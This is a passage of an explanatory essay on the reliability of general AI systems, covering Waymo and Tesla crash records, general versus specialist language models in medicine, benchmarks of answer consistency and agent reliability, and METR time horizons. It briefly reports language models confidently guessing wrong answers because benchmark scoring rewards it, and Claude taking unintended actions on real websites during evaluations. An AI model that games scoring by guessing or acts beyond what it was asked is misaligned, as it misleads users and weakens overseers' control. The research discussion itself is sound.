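The overall reduction in injury crashes has held steady as the service has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, and the company has reported 82% in each of its updates at 170, 220 and 271 million miles. This is evidence against the failure claim, since the cars did not crash noticeably more often as they began driving on new streets. But engineers were improving the software throughout, which weakens this evidence. The new cities may have been harder for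 the cars, with the software improvements offsetting the added difficulty.

Waymo leaves freeways out of this record because it has driven too few miles on them, and none of the five areas has much snow. The 82% may not apply on freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds, or in snow, which can hide the lane markings.

When a driverless car service enters a new city, an insurer has to judge how far its record in other cities applies there. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, estimates how much weight to give a city's own record and how much to give the other cities. Using 648 Waymo crashes in four cities, Jang gives a city's own record between 12% and 46% of the weight. Combining the cities produced much better predictions than treating each one alone, so experience in one city helps predict risk in another.

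Jang also tried to have the insurer draw most on data from the most similar cities, by training a small neural network on features such as road layout and junction density. This was an attempt to measure similarity, which Littlewood and Strigini could not find a way to do for software. Four cities were too few to show whether the network worked better than simpler methods, and Jang estimates that about twelve would be needed.

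### Failures without a crash

Some of Waymo's best-known failures hardly affect its crash rate. In 2025 its cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their warning lights flashing, first in Atlanta and then repeatedly in Austin. Drivers must stop for these buses because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation, and Waymo recalled its software that December to correct the fault, but Austin's school district reported further cases afterwards. Passing a bus illegally doesn't add to the injury figures unless the car hits someone, but it could eventually kill a child.

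In the same month, a large power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. The company explained that its cars could cross a junction with dead lights but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm, and that so many requests came at once that a backlog built up. It suspended the service and later updated the software to account for widespread power cuts. Tests with one dead traffic light at a time would not have revealed this problem, because it arose when many cars needed the same few staff at once. Cars in a fleet may therefore fail together, even if each copes well on its own.

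A stopped car enters the crash record only if another vehicle hits it. If two drivers swerve around a stopped Waymo car and hit each other, Waymo leaves the crash out of its comparison with human drivers, because police records would not count an untouched human-driven car either. This treats both kinds of car the same way, but if driverless cars caused such crashes more often than human drivers do, the comparison would not show it.

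Regulators have started to collect other evidence. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces that companies must now report immobilised vehicles, hard braking and system failures. Emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. The state can also restrict the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather it drives, so it can respond to a failure without banning the service.

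### Driving almost anywhere with a person watching

Tesla sells a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) that can steer, brake and accelerate on most kinds of road, a much wider range than Waymo's. It is Level 2 automation, so the driver has to keep watching and is supposed to take over whenever the software can't handle a situation.

The crash record of a system that a driver supervises measures the car and the driver together. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99 in 100, so one mistake gets through per million miles. An update then makes the software ten times better, but the driver has so little to do that he now catches only 90 in 100. One mistake per million miles still gets through, so the crash rate stays the same. Neither before nor after the update does that rate measure how safe the car would be with nobody watching. IIHS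 warns that the monotony of supervising wears down people's attention and that many drivers trust these systems too much.

The public data on Tesla are not enough to determine whether its broader system is less reliable than Waymo's narrower one, though they do show how much harder the broader one is to assess. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most crash reports for Level 2 systems concern Teslas, but attributes this to the size of the fleet and not necessarily to a higher risk per mile. A fair comparison would need the miles driven with the system on, by type of road, and the number of times the driver prevented a crash. It would also need comparable miles by similar drivers in similar cars with the system off.

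Developers of both kinds of car have begun to build their software around foundation models, hoping that broad training will help with rare situations. This might reduce failures like those at the school buses, much as training on varied pictures helped CLIP recognize sketches. Waymo's public figures cannot yet confirm this, because they combine results from the older and newer software. The steady 82% reduction in injury crashes could mean that the new software made little difference, or that it helped but harder driving in new cities hid the improvement.

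## Language models compared with single-task models

Language models are easier to compare than driverless cars, because researchers can put the same questions to a general model and to one built for a single field, while nobody can yet compare a broad driverless car with a narrow one on the same roads. General language models have outperformed specialized ones in some prominent comparisons since 2023, but it is much harder to predict which questions they will get wrong.

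### General models against specialists

GPT-4 also beat a specialized model in medicine, as it did BloombergGPT on financial tasks. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Harsha Nori and others at Microsoft gave GPT-4 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. With carefully designed prompts but no extra medical training, it got 90.2% right. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine, had scored 86.5%, so GPT-4 made about a quarter fewer mistakes.

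BloombergGPT and Med-PaLM 2 were both less narrow than MYCIN, since BloombergGPT was trained on general text as well as financial text and Med-PaLM 2 began as a general model. A stronger general model beat a weaker one with specialist training, but this does not quite rule out that breadth reduces performance, because GPT-4 might have done better still with the same medical tuning.

Small language models trained for a single task have outperformed general models at classifying text. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models in Text Classification* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) tested both on tasks such as detecting emotions or party positions. The small models were trained on labelled examples of each task, while the general models, which included GPT-4, were given none, and this difference explains part of the small models' advantage. A company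 with thousands of labelled messages has the same advantage, and a small model is cheap to run.

An ordinary program is better still for exact tasks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a general model, answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. A one-line program gets the correct answer, 1, every time. The model receives the word in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word and counted one D, so a better general model avoided the error without being narrower. A general model can also pass such a question to a calculator or a short program, in which case the reliable part of the system is narrow.

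The most consistent models are not always the most accurate. *Are LLMs reliable?* (2025) reports a test of clinical note writing in which two small Llama models and Claude Haiku produced exactly the same text on every run. In most families, the larger models were more accurate but varied their wording more. The meaning of every model's notes was still more than 96% consistent, so the variation in wording is less important. The small models were also general-purpose, so the test is evidence about the effect of size, not specialisation.

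### Microsoft's diagnostic system

The largest recent test in medicine compared a mostly general system, Microsoft's MAI-DxO, with doctors. MAI-DxO works through a patient's case step by step, as INTERNIST-I did in part. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up of the first version. Each case starts as a short summary. The diagnostician, human or machine, then asks questions and orders tests, and a separate language model reveals a finding only when asked for it. Every test adds to an estimated bill. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

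MAI-DxO has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost, and one checks for mistakes. The panel then asks a question, orders a test, or commits to a diagnosis.

According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), its system got 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* right, while generalist physicians with reference materials got 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that there were 304 journal cases and that doctors without references scored 22%.

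Access to references made a large difference. In Microsoft's 2025 test, the physicians could not use search engines or textbooks or consult colleagues, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out. They scored 19.9%, and the system scored 85%, more than four times as high. In the fairer test, where doctors could use references, the system scored 2.3 times as high as they did.

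It still left out specialists, who would normally handle such patients, perhaps as a team. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not show what would have happened to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

Most of the diagnostic skill of Microsoft's system comes from the general-purpose language model it uses. Microsoft tried models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best and that much of the improvement came from the models themselves. The task-specific part consists of the panel's roles, the cost estimates and the rules for taking turns. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model got 78.6% of cases right on its own, at an estimated $7,850 in tests and visits per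 case. With the panel, it got 79.9% right for $2,396. At that setting, the task-specific part cut costs by more than two thirds but added little accuracy. A more expensive setting reached 85%.

Other results fit this division of labour. OpenAI's o1, a general model with no such panel, outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). In *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, Xi (2026) reports that in 200 cases the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which models were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing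 the alternatives a doctor should consider before reaching it.

INTERNIST-I scored 58% in its 1982 test and MAI-DxO scored 83% on cases from the same journal, but the two scores are only loosely comparable. Miller and colleagues counted every major diagnosis a patient had, while Microsoft counted whether the system reached the expected diagnosis in each case. Many medical tests have also been introduced since 1982. The groups of people the systems were compared with differed even more. The experts in the 1982 test found 81% of the diagnoses, so a contest between MAI-DxO and today's specialists might be close.

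AI systems have grown more general over four decades with no visible loss of accuracy on hard diagnostic cases. MAI-DxO, whose underlying models were not built for diagnosis, correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 cases. It still got about 52 wrong, and a doctor who relied on it would want to know which ones.

### More right answers, and more wrong ones

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied how well people can anticipate such errors. Their paper is the best-known evidence that progress has made language models less reliable in one important sense. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. Some were raw models, trained only to predict text, and others were trained further to follow instructions, often with human feedback.

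The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information, such as shortening the talks in a conference timetable. The researchers wrote 15 natural wordings for each kind of question and collected about 4.2 million answers. They rated each question from 0 to 100 by the percentage of people they expected to get it wrong. Turning "efe" into a word scored 18, and unscrambling the 16 letters of "acknowledgements" scored 97.

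Difficulty concordance measures how closely a model's errors follow this scale. Concordance is perfect if the model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. Suppose one model solves the 60 easiest of 100 anagrams, while another solves 80, with its 20 failures spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest. The second is more accurate, but a user who gives each model only the 50 easiest anagrams will see no errors from the first and about ten from the second.

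Zhou and colleagues found that all the models did worse on harder questions, but none reliably answered even the easy ones across the five subjects. One exception was science, where GPT-4 got almost all the easy questions right. The LLaMA models got fewer than 60% right even at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones.

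Task avoidance is how often a model gives no real answer, for example by saying that it cannot help. Suppose an early model gets 40 of 100 questions right, avoids 50 and gets 10 wrong, and its successor gets 65 right, avoids 5 and gets 30 wrong. The successor is more accurate, but it gives three times as many wrong answers, and the share of attempted questions answered wrongly rises from 20% to 32%. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in instruction-trained models, which gave more right answers and more wrong ones because they rarely avoided questions. People who checked the answers often missed the errors on hard questions.

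The early models deserve only limited credit for avoiding questions, because the researchers counted irrelevant text as avoidance. A raw model that continued a question with more questions was not being careful, but its failure was easier to notice than a plausible wrong answer.

Prompt stability is the chance that an answer stays right, or stays wrong, when the wording changes. The researchers average two probabilities,

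*s* = ½ [Pr(right with new wording | right before) + Pr(wrong with new wording | wrong before)]

and rescale the result so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 1 becomes 100. Imagine two models that are both right 80% of the time. One always gets the same 80% of questions right however a user words them, so both probabilities are 1 and it scores 100. The other gets every question right with 12 of the 15 wordings. Its probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5, so it scores 0. Larger models and those with instruction training were more stable on this measure, but some questions at every level of difficulty still depended on the wording.

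All 32 models were general, so the study cannot show whether a narrow model would have failed less. It is better evidence for the verification claim, because a tester who found that one of these models could add 50-digit numbers could not safely conclude that it could add 3,913 and 92.

### Tests of newer models

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected similar failures from four newer models. OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The researchers call these examples anecdotal and chose them to illustrate the problem, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

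Tests of models from 2025 give more mixed results. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) measures reliable@10, which counts a success only if a model handles ten closely related versions of a request. On requests with a word limit, GPT-5 scored 96.0% for ordinary accuracy and 88.0% for reliable@10. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, scored 83.1% and 40.0%.

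If GPT-5 had failed at random, it would have handled all ten versions of a request only 0.96<sup>10</sup>, or 66%, of the time. It did so more often, so its failures must cluster on certain requests. This helps testers, because a request that has worked in several versions is likely to work in the next.

Models have also become better at declining some questions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tests four smaller models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They handled rewording well, and scored between 0.92 and 0.95 out of 1 for correctly declining to answer when a question lacked necessary information. They did much worse when a question rested on an impossible premise or when their instructions conflicted.

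*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* finds near-perfect accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The remaining errors were concentrated in questions that needed probability calculations or concerned changing science, and a geneticist might well have predicted that those questions would be risky. But models from different developers often gave the same wrong answer to the hardest questions, so a hospital that used a second model to check the first would miss those errors. Separately written versions of a program failed together in a similar way in the experiment that Butler and Finelli describe.

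### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation for the decline in avoidance. Developers tune models to do well on tests, and most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is unsure of somebody's birthday might therefore earn a point by guessing a date, but can't earn one by admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

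They propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and a mistake would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a chance *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Guessing gains points on average only when *p* is above the stated confidence *t*, and loses points when *p* is below it. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, although Kalai and colleagues give it as 2.

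Two models might each be able to answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 30, one model responds "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 6 right and 24 wrong.

| Required confidence | Penalty per mistake | Careful model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 70 | 52 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 70 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 70 | −140 |

Ordinary scoring ranks the guessing model higher, although any user who acts on its answers would be worse off. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few hallucination tests will not change this as long as the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. Human ratings can have a similar effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones.

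Scoring explains why models keep guessing after their final training, but some errors arise earlier. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a raw model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. When many facts appear only once, many others are probably missing from the data altogether. Broad use leads to more of these errors if it brings more questions about obscure facts.

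Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs of a version of the trade-off. For many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or be unable to produce some valid ones. Breadth here means the variety of things a model can say, not the number of tasks it does. Training on zero-or-one scores would reward guessing in a narrow medical model just as it does in a general one, and a general model could avoid many errors by answering "I don't know" more often.

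That requires some way to tell when an answer is doubtful. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models estimate their own chance of being right reasonably well on multiple-choice questions. It also cites a proof that every language model will hallucinate on some input, though the proof does not limit how rare these errors can be.

### Predicting success from a task's demands

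Testers would need far fewer tests if they could predict a model's success on a task it has never tried. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on the *Nature* paper, present a method for this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They rate each question on 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the question is. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic.

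A language model applies the scales, so rating a new task takes little human work. The researchers used it to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and gave the questions to 15 models. They defined a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it gets half the questions right. In their example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds the model's ability on that scale. Unlike an average score, this profile of abilities also explains the failure.

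To predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, the researchers trained a simple statistical program on the ratings, plus a rating of how easily the question can be guessed. They scored the program by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates.

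| Questions to predict | Score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

On familiar tasks, the strongest models were not the hardest to predict. GPT-4o had the highest predictability score, 0.88, while Babbage, a weak model from OpenAI, had 0.79. This qualifies the *Nature* paper, since errors that look haphazard on one scale of human difficulty can be fairly regular on 18 scales. But on questions from new benchmarks, the score fell most for reasoning models such as o1, the kind that developers have since relied on most. The researchers attribute the drop to a shortage of very hard questions and expect better coverage of the scales to help, but they have not yet shown that it does.

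Littlewood and Strigini had no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software were. The scales partly solve this problem by providing such a measure for tasks. A company with 1,000 uses for a model could rate the demands of each, test the model on a selection of them, and keep people in charge of the uses where the predicted success rate is low.

However, the predictions are far too coarse for critical work. On new benchmarks, they missed the actual success rate by about 4 percentage points on average, which is 40 times a target failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If a model is predicted to succeed 99.9% of the time, the true rate could easily be 96%. For any use that needs a guarantee of 99.9%, the company would still have to run its own 3,000 tests.

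## General agents on repeated tasks

Even an exact success rate would not show whether an agent succeeds at the same task every time. An agent that handles refunds for an airline may receive the same request hundreds of times a week, and two customers in the same situation should get the same answer.

### One success in four, or four in four

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt. In four attempts, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.2<sup>4</sup>), but only a 41% chance of succeeding every time (0.8<sup>4</sup>).

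Researchers call the first of these measures pass@k and the second pass^k, where *k* is the number of attempts. If *p* is the agent's success rate on one task, then

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

pass^k = average of *p*<sup>*k*</sup>

with both averages taken over all the tasks in a test. A programmer who asks for four versions of a function and keeps whichever one works cares about pass@4. An airline can't discard its wrong answers in this way, because each one has already gone to a customer, so pass^k is the better guide.

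The gap between the two measures depends on how failures are spread across tasks. An agent that always fails on the same tasks and always succeeds on the rest gets the same score on both measures for any *k*. Real agents fail consistently on some tasks and only sometimes on others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, gives an example. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

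If the GPT-5 agent has a 50% chance of success on each of the mixed tasks, its average success rate is 50%, its pass@4 is 65% and its pass^4 is 35%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would have the same average, but a pass@4 of 94% and a pass^4 of 6%. The GPT-5 agent is much more useful, as long as someone can identify which tasks belong to which third.

### Twelve measures of reliability

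Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service, the agent talks to a customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which may have to browse the web, work with files and reason through several steps.

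The twelve measures cover four dimensions of reliability, which the researchers took from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

| Dimension | What it covers | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result, similar actions and similar cost each time | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Accuracy holds up when conditions change | Five rewordings of every task, faults injected with a probability of 20%, and changed data formats |
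| Predictability | The agent's confidence matches its success | The agent rates its own confidence after finishing |
| Safety | Few broken rules, and little harm from those it breaks | A language model looks for violations and rates them |

The main consistency measure starts from *p*, now the share of a task's five runs that succeed. Outcomes that are either right or wrong have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when half the runs succeed. The score compares the variance with that maximum:

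1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/0.25 = (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. The agent's score is the average over all tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for finding a mistake in the preprint's version of this calculation. The preprint probably divided the variance by the largest value possible at the task's own success rate, and an appendix to the final version still describes the calculation this way. That value is *p*(1 − *p*), which is the variance itself, so the ratio is 1 for every task with mixed results. A task that succeeded four times out of five would score the same as one that succeeded three times.

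The corrected score is still 1 when an agent fails a task in all five runs, because the agent is perfectly consistent. Five runs are also too few to detect occasional failures reliably. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will succeed in all five runs, and get a perfect score, 59% of the time. A coin toss should score 0, but with five tosses its average score is 0.2.

The researchers measured robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its ordinary accuracy and capping the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% with reworded instructions scores 0.9.

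Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it completes 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence on the tasks it completes than on those it fails. An agent that always reports 70% confidence and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help users decide which results to check. The Brier score combines both parts. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The agent that always reports 70% scores 0.79. An equally accurate agent that reports 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures scores 0.97.

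The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety stays separate, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still get a good average.

### What the tests found

Consistency was low for every model. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on other runs. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Their computing use also varied widely between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA.

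This happened even though Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much chance goes into a model's choice of words, to zero where possible. Even at zero, small differences in rounding and server load can still change a model's output. Reasoning models don't let users choose the temperature, so the researchers left them at their default settings. Some of the newer models' inconsistency may therefore come from ordinary random sampling, which the tests of the older models mostly excluded.

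In the robustness tests, rewording the instructions surprisingly caused more trouble than failed tools or changed data formats. Most models coped well with tool failures and format changes, so those tests hardly separated them, but models differed considerably in how well they handled rewording. An agent might recover from a search tool that timed out but fail when a customer wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The newest models handled rewording modestly better.

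Calibration, or how closely an agent's reported confidence matches its actual success rate, improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination, or how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse than their predecessors.

Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation for all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Most violations were low or moderate in severity, but a benchmark with a fixed list of rules can't cover everything an agent might do. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

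### Structured work and open-ended work

Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench over the two years of releases, but barely improved on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline customer service tasks are more structured, which makes consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended tasks offer more ways to fail. This fits the idea that reliability is harder to achieve over a wider range of situations.

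This evidence does not directly test the failure claim because no narrow agent attempted the same tasks. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty, scoring and the software that connects the model to its tools, and the τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks.

There were only 26 because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy was higher on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set, and so was predictability for almost every agent. An agent that solves a task correctly and confidently looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The errors had much less effect on consistency and robustness. This is good evidence for the verification claim, since nearly half the specification was faulty even in a fairly structured area, and those faults caused part of the agents'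 apparent unreliability.

Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with a model's size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem.

The way the score counts repeated failure may also contribute. Suppose a small model always completes the same 40 of 100 tasks and never completes the others. A larger model always completes those 40 and 20 more, and has a 50% chance of completing each of the remaining 40.

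| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 40% | 80% |
| Consistency, given enough runs | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| pass^4 | 40% | 62.5% |

The larger model is at least as good on every task, but the smaller one is more consistent. A company that could identify the smaller model's 40 tasks in advance might prefer that model because its results would be predictable. As with the clinical notes, this finding is about model size, not breadth.

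### How closely reliability follows accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues write in a summary for general readers that models have become far more capable in two years but only slightly more reliable. More accurate models were not necessarily more reliable, and the link between accuracy and reliability was weakest on GAIA. The researchers accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but they argue that current agents are far from perfect accuracy.

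The reliability measures partly depend on accuracy. If an agent has the same success rate on every task, raising that rate from 80% to 95% lifts its consistency score from 0.36 to 0.81, and a rate of 99% gives 0.96. The Brier score also tends to rise with accuracy. This makes the small change in the overall score more striking, although the different treatment of reasoning models may partly explain it.

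A reviewer on PREreview, a platform for public reviews of preprints, asked whether the twelve measures are separate. If consistent models also tend to be well calibrated, the overall score counts one strength twice. The reviewer also questioned the equal weights, since a bank would care far more about harmful errors than about varying costs. Another objection was that self-reported confidence can change with the wording of the request. The safety results also depend on how reliably a language model judges them.

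Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They also note that they used a single set-up for each benchmark, and that zero temperature may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy. Consistency is not always desirable either, because an agent that produces the same ten ideas whenever someone asks for new ones would score well but be of little use.

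Establishing high reliability would also take far more testing. By the rule of three, showing that an agent fails a given task less than 1% of the time takes 300 runs without a failure. Testing all 165 GAIA tasks this way would take 49,500 runs, compared with 825 for five runs of each task. Those 49,500 runs would still cover only one wording of each task.

### METR's task lengths

The length of a task also affects how often agents succeed. METR times human experts on a set of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed 80% of the time. These horizons measure task difficulty rather than the agents' own working time, which is usually several times shorter.

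Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon, hours | 80% horizon, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | 49 (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) | 66 (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | 70 (27–170) |

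An agent that succeeds 50% of the time on tasks requiring a day and a half of work succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks requiring a little over an hour. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled and the 80% horizon rose by about 40%, but the confidence intervals are too wide to show that the two grew at different rates. Across many models, METR finds very similar trends in both horizons.

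METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. The horizons come from a curve of the form

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. The two values for Opus 4.6 imply a *b* of about 0.6, and the curve then reaches 99% at 19 seconds. That is an extrapolation far beyond the useful data. METR explains that a proper estimate would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort it.

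Even the 50% figures are uncertain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test has few very long tasks and that their human times are more often guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change the rate at which they double. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) finds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

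In its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR uses a harder set of tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at 50% success, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. For the same update, METR also tested work that needs judgement by asking models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

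Horizons seem much shorter in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of agents to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while a colleague's request may depend on months of shared context. Some of the staff's requests may also have been impossible, which would unfairly shorten the real-world horizon.

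Success also varies sharply within one workplace. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. These results cover models from the second half of 2026 but don't show how often an agent would succeed if it repeated the same task. The tests by Rabanser and colleagues are a better guide to that, though they cover models from mid-2026.

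### How small errors add up

A common explanation for why long tasks are difficult is that errors accumulate. If an agent must get every step right, and has the same independent chance *q* of getting each one right, its chance of completing *n* steps is *q*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
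| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

People make mistakes all day and still finish long projects because they notice and correct most of them. An agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs none of its errors has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps and almost no chance of completing 1,000. If it repairs 90% of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting mistake, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises to 90%. To have a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps, it would have to repair about 99% of its errors. Repairs take extra steps, which can also go wrong, but that makes little difference when errors are rare.

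In METR's figures, success falls more slowly with task length than it would if an agent had a constant chance of failing in each minute of work. A constant chance would make the agent's 50% horizon about 3.1 times its 80% horizon (ln 0.5/ln 0.8), but for the three models in the table above it is between 5 and 10 times as long. This could happen because agents correct their own mistakes, or because the tasks are mixed, with some short ones that the agent always fails and some long ones that it finds easy, as with GPT-5's three groups. The horizons alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

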